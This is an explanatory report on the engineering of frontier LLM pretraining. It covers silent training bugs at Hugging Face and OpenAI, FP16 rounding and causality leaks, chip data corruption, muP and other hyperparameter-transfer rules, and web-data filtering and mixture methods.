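Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* documents one such error from start to finish. It occurred in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100s. The logs looked normal for the first two days. But the team was also comparing checkpoints with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters. At about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though it was larger and had better data.

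The engineers had already tested each change to the architecture and data, so they suspected the training software. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism across two, which nobody had tested separately. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design twice, with and without tensor parallelism. The version trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

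The cause was how the software set the starting weights. Each GPU fills its part of the network with random numbers before training begins. Both GPUs started their random number generators from the same seed, so the two parts were correlated when they should have been independent. Adding each GPU's index to its seed fixed the problem, and the two versions then matched.

Once the team had noticed the gap, it found the bug in a day. It then restarted from the beginning, discarding the training done on about 9% of the planned tokens. Without the restart, Hugging Face expected to end up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 that had cost almost twice as much to train.

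Earlier trials at 3 billion parameters hadn't exposed the fault because they all used tensor parallelism, so all of them performed worse than they should have and comparing them couldn't reveal the problem. The bug may also have affected the team's choice of optimizer. Muon and another newer method diverged more often at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and the team settled on a standard version of Adam. Hugging Face thinks the seed bug may have caused the extra divergence but hasn't confirmed it. The bug was in Nanotron, the company's open training library, so other users could have had the same problem without knowing it.

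### The least likely suspect at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI published a conversation about training GPT-4.5, which needed more compute than any single cluster had. During the run, the engineers investigated several problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, they voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer, a fault in PyTorch's ordinary summation function, got the fewest votes.

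OpenAI wrote most of its GPU code in the Triton language. In excerpts that Lockwood transcribed from the conversation, a speaker explains that the team used PyTorch's versions only for operations that didn't matter much. Hamamoto (2026) adds in *Behind GPT-4.5* that the bug made the program access the wrong part of memory, but only with certain patterns of data. He wrote the article with help from AI, so these details are less certain. An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing a path that OpenAI used but most users never do, and fixing it resolved all the outstanding problems.

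This fault crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps. A team with automatic restarts could have tolerated the crashes, and one speaker called the fault "very easy to dismiss". But when a program accesses the wrong memory and the address is valid, it may continue with a wrong number instead of crashing. A rare crash can therefore be worth investigating even when restarts are automatic.

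The team also said that a run's health is hard to judge. Asked how often something looks really bad and then turns out to be fine, one member answered "probably about half the time", and added that a lower figure would mean they weren't looking closely enough. Someone also compared interpreting the noisy signals to "reading tea leaves". That many false alarms is reasonable if an investigation takes a few days and a missed fault could spoil months of training. But the figure covers only problems that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the team missed.

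The GPT-4.5 engineers had mistaken one fault for several, and others at OpenAI later made the opposite mistake in a data service for ChatGPT rather than a training run. Bronson (2026) recounts in *Core dump epidemiology* that they took a series of strange crashes for a single bug, and ruled out bad hardware because the crashes came from several regions. When they sorted a year of crash records automatically, they found two groups, one from a single machine whose processor miscalculated and the other from an 18-year-old bug in a public software library. An engineer who had learned from GPT-4.5 to look for one common cause would have been misled here.

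### Rounding errors and leaks from later tokens

Dwarkesh describes two more kinds of silent error in his notes on failed runs. His accounts are second-hand, from a conversation with someone he doesn't name. In one account, OpenAI's original GPT-4 run went badly at first because the GPUs combined their results in FP16, the 16-bit format that also caused trouble for GLM-130B.

FP16 numbers get further apart as they get larger. Between 1 and 2 they are about 0.001 apart, between 1,024 and 2,048 they are 1 apart, and between 2,048 and 4,096 they are 2 apart. Suppose a program adds 1 to a running total 10,000 times. The total is exact up to 2,048. The next result should be 2,049, but that lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. Every later addition disappears in the same way. The final answer is 2,048 instead of 10,000, about five times too low.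 (In Dwarkesh's version, the total sticks at 1,024 and comes out ten times too low, but FP16 can represent 1,025.)

If a program repeatedly adds 1 to a running total stored in BF16, the total sticks at 256 because BF16 has too few digits to represent 257. A 32-bit total would be exact up to about 16.8 million, so a program can avoid the problem by keeping the total in 32 bits, even if the numbers it adds have only 16. Real gradients include positive and negative numbers, so the damage would rarely be this extreme, but small contributions can still be lost when the total is large.

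Errors in the same direction do more harm than random ones. If 10,000 additions each have a random error of size ε, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 100ε. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is off by 10,000ε.

The other kind of error lets later tokens influence earlier ones. A language model should predict each token only from those before it, because the later ones don't exist yet when it writes text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token usually goes to the experts with the highest scores for it, which can overload some of them. In a method called expert choice, each expert instead takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and three successive tokens score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. It takes the first and third. If the third had scored 0.5, the expert would have taken the second instead,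 so whether it takes the second token depends on the third. The same error occurs if an overloaded expert drops the tokens with the lowest scores.

Such a leak can be harder to notice than a rounding error because information about later tokens may make the training loss look better. To test for it directly, one can change the last token of a text and check whether the predictions at earlier positions change. Dwarkesh passes on rumours that expert choice explains why Llama 4 was underwhelming and that dropped tokens were a problem for Gemini 2 Pro. He says he doesn't fully understand why such a small leak would do so much harm.

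### Chips that return wrong results

A processor with a hidden defect can produce wrong numbers even when the code is correct, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

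Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each one and on a healthy partner. The software did every operation in a fixed order, so healthy servers produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from a fault. An average of nearly 3% of the values in the forward attention calculation were wrong on the worst server, while three servers produced no errors in that experiment. Errors in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of its size.

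In pretraining, the loss curves looked the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' parameters drifted apart. One model matched its healthy counterpart exactly for about 450 steps before an error made it diverge. The drift may be harmless. When used to fine-tune an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy one, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been reordered. On one faulty server, however, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored zero on a test where the healthy version got 91%.

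These were short runs on single servers, so they are weak evidence about months of training on thousands of servers. In a large cluster, averaging a faulty machine's gradient with those from healthy machines would dilute a small error. But an enormous value, or a NaN (the code for an invalid number), would spread to every GPU through the shared gradient.

Ma and colleagues found that checksums on matrix multiplications didn't reliably catch the errors, and they suggest having a spare group of GPUs redo one working group's calculation at each step and compare the gradients. With 100 working groups, this would take 1% more hardware and could check each group once every 100 steps, though it might miss intermittent faults.

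Other researchers recompute only where errors seem most dangerous. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for signs of a harmful update and then recomputes the latest step. It worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in the attention queries and keys during the forward calculation had lasting effects. Its software recomputes that part and uses safeguards that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time. It was tested with artificial faults on two small models, and Ma and colleagues caution that simulated faults may differ from real ones.

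### How teams look for silent errors

Comparing gradients bit for bit works only if training is reproducible. Rounding can prevent that by making a sum depend on the order of addition. In FP16, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. If GPUs combine gradients in a varying order, two correct runs will differ slightly, and engineers can't tell a fault from rounding. With a fixed order, any difference means something is wrong. The data has to be reproducible too, and in its teaching slides Argonne National Laboratory (2026) requires that the same seed, data files and weights give the same batch in every run.

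A run can be reproducible and still wrong, as SmolLM3's would have been with its seed bug. A team can find such bugs by comparing its fast code with a simpler version it trusts, as Hugging Face did when it trained a model with and without tensor parallelism. But the simpler version usually has to run on only a few GPUs, so this comparison misses faults that appear only in large models.

Changing one thing at a time leaves fewer possible causes to check when a run degrades. The SmolLM3 engineers found their bug in a day because they had tested nearly everything else. Hamamoto reports that the GPT-4.5 team began its trials with GPT-4's configuration and added new elements one by one. Dwarkesh's contact also stressed discipline when combining compute multipliers, because each may carry a subtle bias. If ten improvements each contained a hidden fault that wasted 2% of the compute, together they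 would waste about 18%.

Large trial runs can expose faults that are too rare for small tests to catch. Suppose a fault affects each GPU once in 10 million steps on average. A trial of 10,000 steps on 100 GPUs has only about a 10% chance of encountering it, but the same trial on 10,000 GPUs should encounter it about ten times. OpenAI did "a number of very large de-risking runs" for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's excerpts, and Deciphr AI says preparations began about a year before the main run. Few organisations have enough processors for such trials, so a lack of compute explains some of the apparent lack of skill in catching these faults.

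### Whether a team can learn the causes once

Dwarkesh's contact thinks that numerical precision alone can go wrong in many ways during a training run, and that new ones will keep emerging at larger scales. The contact was disagreeing with Dwarkesh's comparison of failed runs to ageing. Some people argue that there are only about five ways to die of old age, and that curing those would nearly solve the problem. If runs also failed in only a few ways, a team could learn them once and then train smoothly.

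Many faults are of familiar kinds, so remembering old ones helps. Before SmolLM3's final launch, the loss looked noisier than expected, which reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug from a few years earlier. They checked the new data loader and found that it read long documents in order, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. Teams can build checks for such faults, including the rounding and causality errors, into open software.

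But a list of known faults would hardly have led anyone to PyTorch's sum, and heavier use can expose bugs in software that has worked for years. The old library bug in Bronson's case could cause a crash only if a signal arrived within a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Signals came every 10⁻² seconds, so the chance of a crash was about 10⁻⁸ each time the program used the faulty code. An overloaded server used it about 10,000 times a second, which would cause a crash every 10,000 seconds on average, or just under three hours.

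The contact is therefore probably right that new faults will keep appearing, but this doesn't make long experience necessary. The GPT-4.5 engineers had long experience and still voted for the wrong causes. They found the bug by refusing to ignore a rare crash and by reading the code, and Hugging Face found its own bug with a controlled comparison. A capable new team can practise these methods on small models.

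A new team is less likely to have a trustworthy earlier run to compare against. The SmolLM3 engineers noticed their problem only because they had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints, and they advise others to ask open-model developers for checkpoints. That helps a team training at a scale open developers have already reached. At the frontier, usually only the few companies that trained the previous generation have comparable checkpoints.

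## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before a run begins, the team has to choose the learning rate, batch size and many smaller settings, and it can't do this by testing different values on the full model. Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million GPU-hours to train. Testing eight learning rates with eight batch sizes each would have required 64 such runs, occupying Meta's 16,000 GPUs for about 14 years. Stopping each run early wouldn't solve the problem, because the best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts.

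Teams therefore tune small models and carry the settings over to the large one (hyperparameter transfer), but copying them unchanged is risky. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best learning rate for a simple network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width (the number of values a layer uses to represent each input) grew from 256 to 8,192. A translation model diverged when the researchers gave it the settings of a model a quarter as wide. Before the paper, practitioners had mostly guessed how to adjust the settings, with mixed results. The paper gave a formula for some of those adjustments.

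### Why wider layers need a lower learning rate

Each output of a hidden layer with n inputs is a sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

At the start of training, the weights w are random and unrelated to the inputs x. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Developers normally draw these weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which keeps y about the same size at any width.

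Updates add up differently because the optimizer calculates them from the inputs. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the changes tend to push all n terms in the same direction. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. One step therefore changes the output by about

Δy ≈ η × n × (average size of an input)

At the same learning rate, a layer 32 times as wide changes its output 32 times as much per step, which can be enough to make the model diverge. The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, keeps this change constant by making the learning rate in the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width. If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001, the hidden layers of a model with width 8,192 get 0.001/32, or about 0.00003.

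The output layer, unlike the hidden layers, needs smaller starting weights than usual. During training, the hidden values shift in directions aligned with the output weights, so the terms in each logit's sum also add up instead of cancelling. With starting weights of the usual size, 1/√n, the logits can change by n × 1/√n = √n, which is 16 at width 256 and about 90 at width 8,192. Under muP, the output weights start at a size of 1/n, and their learning rate also falls as 1/n. Queries and keys become correlated during training, which causes the same problem in attention scores, so muP divides the scores by d instead of √d.

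Under muP, the embedding layer keeps the same learning rate as the model gets wider. Each token selects a single row of the layer, so its output involves no sum that grows with width. Lowering the learning rate of the whole model is a poor substitute for muP, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

Engineers can test their muP code with little compute by training models of several widths for a few steps and measuring how much each layer's output changes. If the change grows with width, the code has a mistake.

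For their largest test, Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7% as much compute as the final training. The new model beat the published GPT-3 model of that size and was comparable to the one with 13 billion parameters. However, some of the gain may not have come from the settings. The new model had diverged so often in 16-bit arithmetic that the researchers switched to 32 bits, and their rerun of GPT-3 with its original settings used a different kind of attention by mistake.

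The method has probably reached frontier developers. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that the GPT-4 report cites a muP paper co-written by OpenAI staff, that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used muP, and that Meta had an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

### Formulas fitted to small runs

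A team can also skip the theory, train many small models, record which learning rate and batch size did best, and fit a curve. DeepSeek did this in 2024 with runs of between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since updated, gives the results:

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.125)

batch size = 0.292 × C^0.3271

A hundred times the compute lowers the learning rate by 44% and makes the batch about 4.5 times as large.

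Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted separate effects for the number of parameters N and of tokens D. The work, at the Chinese company StepFun, took 3,700 training runs and nearly a million GPU-hours. They call the result Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

They had left out the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens to use as a test, and they trained 120 models of that size to find the true optimum. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best, and DeepSeek's formula gave one 0.93% above it. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), as assumed above for silent errors, an excess of 0.93% cancels the gain from about 20% more compute.

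This comparison favours Step Law, because Li and colleagues fitted it to runs with the same training recipe as the test. In their recipe, the learning rate falls to a tiny fixed value by the end. Many other teams lower it only to a tenth of its peak, and Li and colleagues show that this difference alone lowers the best peak rate. A formula that is accurate for the team that fitted it may therefore mislead a team with another schedule.

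The formulas differ even on whether more data calls for a higher or lower learning rate. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponent of −0.35 for D, the number of training tokens, compared with +0.307 in Step Law. For a model of fixed size, increasing the training data from 100 billion to 10 trillion tokens would raise the learning rate about fourfold under Step Law and lower it about fivefold under the newer formula.

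Batch size is part of the explanation. Step Law makes the batch 14 times as large over this range, while Zhou and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Larger batches usually allow higher learning rates, and *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) confirms that under certain rules for enlarging the batch, the best learning rate rises with the amount of data. But the common rule, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, accounts for a factor of only 3.7. That leaves a factor of between five and six, some of which may come from different schedules.

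Small errors in the learning rate raise the loss only slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that the loss rises roughly with the square of the error in the logarithm of the learning rate, so missing the best rate by a factor of 5.6 does about six times as much damage as missing it by a factor of two. A team can safely ignore minor disagreements between published formulas, but not a 5.6-fold disagreement.

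### Depth, weight decay and training length

muP is derived only for changes in width, but the best learning rate also changes with the number of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so deeper models make more additions. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each addition by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and adjust several other settings to match. With this method, called CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP used about 12% less compute than muP for models with the most efficient shape and 34% less for very deep ones. All the models were dense, and none had more than 1.9 billion parameters.

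CompleteP also casts doubt on the rule of thumb that a model should be about 100 times as wide as it is deep, which many developers follow because of experiments from 2020. Dey and colleagues argue that those experiments used settings that put deep models at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 performed nearly as well as the best ratio. Experienced engineers could have followed the old rule for years without seeing evidence against it, because their deep models would have had the same disadvantage.

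The new rule needed corrections too. Dey and colleagues had found that only scaling by 1/L works, but Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple got good transfer with 1/√L as well in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). They also found a mistake in the published rule for Adam's small constant, which Dey and colleagues have since corrected in their table and code. Anyone who copied the first version copied the mistake, but outsiders were able to find it because the rule was published.

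Weight decay points to a deeper problem, which is that muP may work for a different reason from the one its derivation gives. In the usual software, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times a constant. After a while the shrinking balances the updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles in proportion to √(ηλ). If muP divides η by 32 and λ stays the same, relative updates in the wide model end up √32, or 5.7, times smaller. This follows the theory, but several groups had found that learning rates then transfer poorly. They transfer well if λ is also multiplied by 32, which keeps ηλ constant and eventually cancels muP's correction.

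Kosson and colleagues trace this to the assumption that updates add up across the inputs while the weights' own contributions cancel. They found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, models of different widths needed the same relative updates, and weight decay provided them. They think muP mostly gives wide models a gentler start, and they could largely replace it with a longer learning-rate warm-up. Their main test used a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens, so it doesn't show what happens at the frontier. But a newcomer who had read only the derivation would have set the weight decay wrongly, and the groups that got it right had learned this by experiment.

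For longer training, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose multiplying the learning rate by

√(growth in batch size / growth in data)

With 100 times the data and the same batch size, the learning rate falls to a tenth. Settings tuned on a model with 50 million parameters were used without further tuning in a run with about 600 times the compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models and Muon

Researchers first worked out most of these rules for dense models trained with Adam, while many recent large models are mixtures of experts trained with Muon. At the Korean company Kakao, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted muP to this combination in *Let's Scale Step by Step*. They made a small model wider and gave it up to eight times as many experts, but kept the number of layers the same. The best learning rate stayed the same as the model grew from 0.6 to 30.7 billion total parameters. They then used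 five small runs to extrapolate the best rate to 10 trillion tokens, and trained a 155-billion-parameter model at that rate. The final run took about 98 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

That run was stable and produced a good model, so the rate was at least reasonable. One run can't show whether another rate would have been better. The method also doesn't predict the batch size, which the team chose to keep its GPUs busy.

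Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted formula with muP on mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained with Adam on 500 billion tokens, and the formula did better at both sizes. After annealing, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with muP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They attribute the result to QK-Norm, the safeguard against growing attention scores, which left muP with less to correct. The scores grew with width, as the theory behind muP predicts, only when the models were trained without QK-Norm.

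This result may be compatible with Kakao's. Kim and colleagues tested transfer across widths with only 1.3 billion tokens per model, and if Kosson and colleagues are right, muP matters mostly at the start of training. *Complete-muE* (2026) reports that settings tuned on a single dense model also transfer to many mixture-of-experts designs with only minor drift.

### Trial runs before the launch

Any of these rules can fail, so teams check them in increasingly large trial runs, like those for the two smaller models that preceded Trinity Large. In each run, the engineers set the learning rate by their rule, compare the loss with their prediction, and look for problems that the smaller models didn't have.

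An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so engineers look at how the gain changes with scale. They can express the gain as a compute multiplier. Suppose a new attention layer has a multiplier of 1.3 at 10²¹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²² and 1.1 at 10²³. The layer helped in every test, but on this trend it would give no gain at 10²⁴. A steady multiplier of 1.1 would be a better reason to adopt it.

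Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for 13 types of component. At 50 million parameters, a model with ordinary settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do as well. At about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times. If the speed-up kept shrinking at that pace, it would vanish after another 25-fold increase in compute. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but a team planning a frontier run would want a third before relying on the method. Zhou and colleagues tried separate learning rates for four groups of parameters and found no significant gain.

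The comparison is fair only if each version has settings that suit it. Otherwise an idea may look good just because it suits the learning rate the team was already using. Retuning every version at every model size multiplies the compute needed, which is one reason reliable rules for transferring settings are so valuable even before the main run.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, describes one such check. Yandex fitted its own formulas for Muon on models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens, then tested the prediction in runs of 2 trillion tokens. Halving the predicted batch size and adjusting the learning rate gave significantly better results on ten benchmarks and significantly worse results on one, with no clear difference on the other 48. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences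 among 59 benchmarks, so the improvement is probably real and the predicted batch size was probably too large, though the average score rose by only half a percentage point.

The engineers had measured loss on documents held out from the training data, as most teams do, but they suspected that this was the wrong loss to minimise. When they ranked their models by this loss and by benchmark scores, the two rankings agreed only 42% of the time. With other sets of text, agreement rose to between 87% and 94%. Some of that improvement comes from selection, because they had picked the code data for its agreement with programming benchmarks. Changing the text raised the predicted best learning rate from 0.00051 to about 0.00082, with an uncertainty of 0.00021. A published formula from another company that uses Muon gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule.

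Yandex also had a loss spike, after values in the expert layers grew rapidly, and its engineers at first blamed the learning rate. They reproduced the problem in a model with the same width but fewer layers, where testing remedies took less compute. Adding a loss term that penalises large expert outputs solved the problem, and the final model trained stably at the predicted learning rate.

### How far the published rules reach

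Setting the learning rate is probably the clearest case in large-scale training of a formula replacing craft. A new team can download muP and CompleteP, or put two numbers into Step Law. Even repeating StepFun's experiments would take about 3% of the GPU-hours that Llama 3.1 405B needed, which any company seriously planning a frontier run could afford.

However, the published tests stop far below the frontier. DeepSeek's largest fitted run used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 120,000 times as much. Apple's transfer covered a factor of 600. Zhou and colleagues extended their predictions by a little more than ten times and say they didn't have the compute to find where either approach stops working. Frontier companies may know, since training each new generation of models tests the rules they used for the last one, but they rarely publish the results.

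Some choices have no agreed formula at any scale. Researchers still disagree about whether the best batch size depends on compute, on the amount of data or on the loss, and many teams use whatever suits their hardware. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) offers a formula that treats batch size and the number of steps separately, which could at least help a team estimate how far a convenient batch size falls short of the best one. Teams also have to decide which text to measure the loss on, which runs to leave out of a fit, and whether a bad result means the rule has failed or the code has a bug. Yandex's small-scale gains from new data, for example, often disappeared in longer runs.

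A newcomer who trains a standard design can probably get close enough to the best settings with public rules, because the loss changes little near them. Experience matters more when the design is new, mainly because it helps people know which predictions to distrust. Yandex discovered that its batch was too large only because it used trillions of tokens of training to check its own formula.

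## Choosing and ordering the training data

Teams can look up a formula for the learning rate but not for choosing the training text. They have to decide what to filter out, in what proportions to mix the rest, and what to save for the end of the run. Meta used a standard architecture for Llama 3 and credits the model's gains over earlier models mainly to better data and longer training. Companies also tend to publish little about their data, which makes data work a plausible place to look for scarce skill but makes that skill hard to recognise.

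### What to filter out

Most training text comes from web crawls, and most of what a crawl collects is unusable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers of a family of open models filtered 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules to remove spam, very short pages, non-English text and similar material left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies reduced this to 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left about 8 trillion tokens. The software for all these steps is public.

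Choosing which of the remaining documents to keep is harder. Most teams use a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples of good and bad text and then scores every document. The Olmo 3 classifier follows the method used for DCLM, an open web corpus from 2024. Its good examples include answers to instructions and replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its bad examples are a sample of ordinary web text. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, uses a classifier to identify educational pages. Meta used Llama 2 to label whether documents met a written list of requirements, then trained a faster program to predict those labels. In each case, "quality" means resemblance to what the developers chose as good, so a useful page in an unusual style may score badly.

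The score doesn't determine how many documents to keep. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets filtered by these classifiers at very different thresholds. Some kept the top 3%, 10% or 20% of documents, and others kept documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored at least 2 or at least 3.

A strict threshold raises the average quality but leaves less text. Suppose a team has 15 trillion tokens and keeps the best 10%. That leaves 1.5 trillion, so a run of 6 trillion tokens has to go through them four times. Keeping 20% would halve the number of passes but admit worse documents. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that up to four passes over the same data do almost no harm, and that further repetition brings diminishing returns. By that rule, the 10% filter is just about acceptable.

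It would not be acceptable for a run as long as DeepSeek-V4's, which used 33 trillion tokens. With the same 15 trillion tokens to choose from, the team would have to keep 55% of them to stay within four passes. The right threshold depends on the length of the run. A trial on 10 billion tokens never runs out of good text, so a team that relies on such trials will probably set its threshold too high for the real run.

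Some developers accept the repetition. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two open models trained on four passes through 570 billion tokens of NVIDIA's best-rated web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in total. Their developers had found earlier that repeating good text can work better than a single pass through a larger, poorer collection.

The Olmo 3 team repeated documents according to their score, rather than only keeping or discarding them. For a run of 250 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 1 trillion, a plain threshold would keep the top quarter and use it once. The team could instead use the top 5% three times (150 billion tokens) and the next 10% once (100 billion). In its tests, such schemes did better than the plain threshold. For one part of the final mix, the team discarded the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times, the most repetition that its experiments supported.

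Reading the documents can be a poor way to check a filter. Meta removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Its staff inspected the results and saw that the rule deleted a lot of good text along with menus and cookie warnings. But the models trained on the filtered text were clearly better, so Meta kept the rule.

### In what proportions to mix

Until recently, many teams set the data mixture by hand. Several published methods now replace this guesswork with a procedure. The team trains many small models, each on a different mixture, and fits a formula that predicts a model's test results from the proportions in its mixture. It then searches for the mixture with the best predicted result and trains the large model on it.

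RegMix, one of the best-known methods, used 512 small models for 17 sources and fitted the results with decision trees. Another, Data Mixing Laws, used 20 models for seven sources and a simple formula. In the version that Chen and colleagues adapted for Olmo 3, each test i has its own equation:

predicted error = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources, and the other numbers come from the fit. Suppose that for a programming test the coefficient for code is −2 and the others are zero. Raising the share of code from 0% to 10% lowers the exponential part from 1 to 0.82, but raising the share from 50% to 60% lowers the exponential part only from 0.37 to 0.30. Each further increase in code helps less and still takes space from text that other tests depend on, so the mixture with the lowest average error usually contains some of every useful source.

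Chen and colleagues list seven choices a team must make before using such a method, including the size and number of the small models. They found that published methods mostly gave no reason for their choices or contradicted one another, so they tested the choices one at a time, with target models of 1 billion parameters. Small models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as the target models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. At 1 million parameters, the size RegMix recommended, the correlation fell to 0.73. But they found that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code was closer to 15 million parameters, so someone who followed the paper would have got worse results than someone who ran the code.

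They also found that about three small models per source are enough, or 75 models for 24 sources. Training them all at the size the Olmo team used (30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens) would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. A single H100 running at a tenth of the speed that Meta's chips averaged for Llama 3.1 405B could finish in about two weeks.

The search also needs a limit on repetition, which earlier methods left out. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the best predicted mixture is 40% code, a run as long as the whole collection would have to use every program eight times. With a limit of k passes, a source's share can't exceed k times its size divided by the length of the run. It also helps not to rely completely on the formula, because in the 1-billion-parameter models, the mixture with the best predicted result did worse than one the team had kept closer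 to the natural proportions of the data.

With 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the best mixture from this work needed about a third as many training steps as the natural proportions to reach the same performance. That is a compute multiplier of about three, more than most of the skills covered so far can offer. But this gain is relative to not adjusting the mixture at all, and a newcomer could at least start from the rough proportions that Meta published for Llama 3, which were 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages.

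People still made important decisions in the Olmo 3 project. The team worked out its web proportions on DCLM because its own web collection wasn't ready, and expected the result to carry over. It set the balance between programming languages in experiments where code had a fixed share of 25%. Its most important decision was which tests to optimise for, since favouring programming, mathematics or general questions produced a different mixture each time. Even the balanced mixture gave slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tests. Developers have to judge how much general knowledge to give up for programming ability, because experiments can't settle that.

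### How far small runs can be trusted

All of this assumes that a mixture good for a small model is also good for a large one, as *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained 1,050 models on 25 training sets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using different random seeds for each combination. For every pair of training sets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

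Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training datasets would work better for a larger target model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. Predictability depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough to predict results on ARC Easy, an easy science exam, but results on some other tests were barely predictable from any model smaller than the target. Predictions also improved when they used the probability a small model gave to the right answer, because that probability can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer.

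An accuracy of 80% is enough to discard bad ideas with little compute, but a team that makes a dozen such choices should expect to get two or three wrong. The largest models in this study are also small, at 1 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B used about 60,000 times as much compute.

Part of the error may come from the way teams run the comparison. Data teams usually train all their small models with the same settings, which seems fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slightly higher learning rate could reverse the result. At the lower of two ordinary rates, a model with 125 million parameters did better on DCLM, and at the higher one it did better on a version with more duplicates removed. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

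change in test loss ≈ −ηa + η²b/2

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how far the training text pushes the model in the direction that helps on the test, and b reflects the curvature of the loss. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.0098 against 0.0090), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.1 (0.085 against 0.080).

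Tuning the settings for each dataset would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues found a method that uses less compute. They train the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than normal, so the b term hardly matters. Across 23 training sets, the ranking from the 125-million-parameter model had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. If this holds for larger models, it prevents an error that even experienced people might miss, since separate teams often choose the data and tune the final run.

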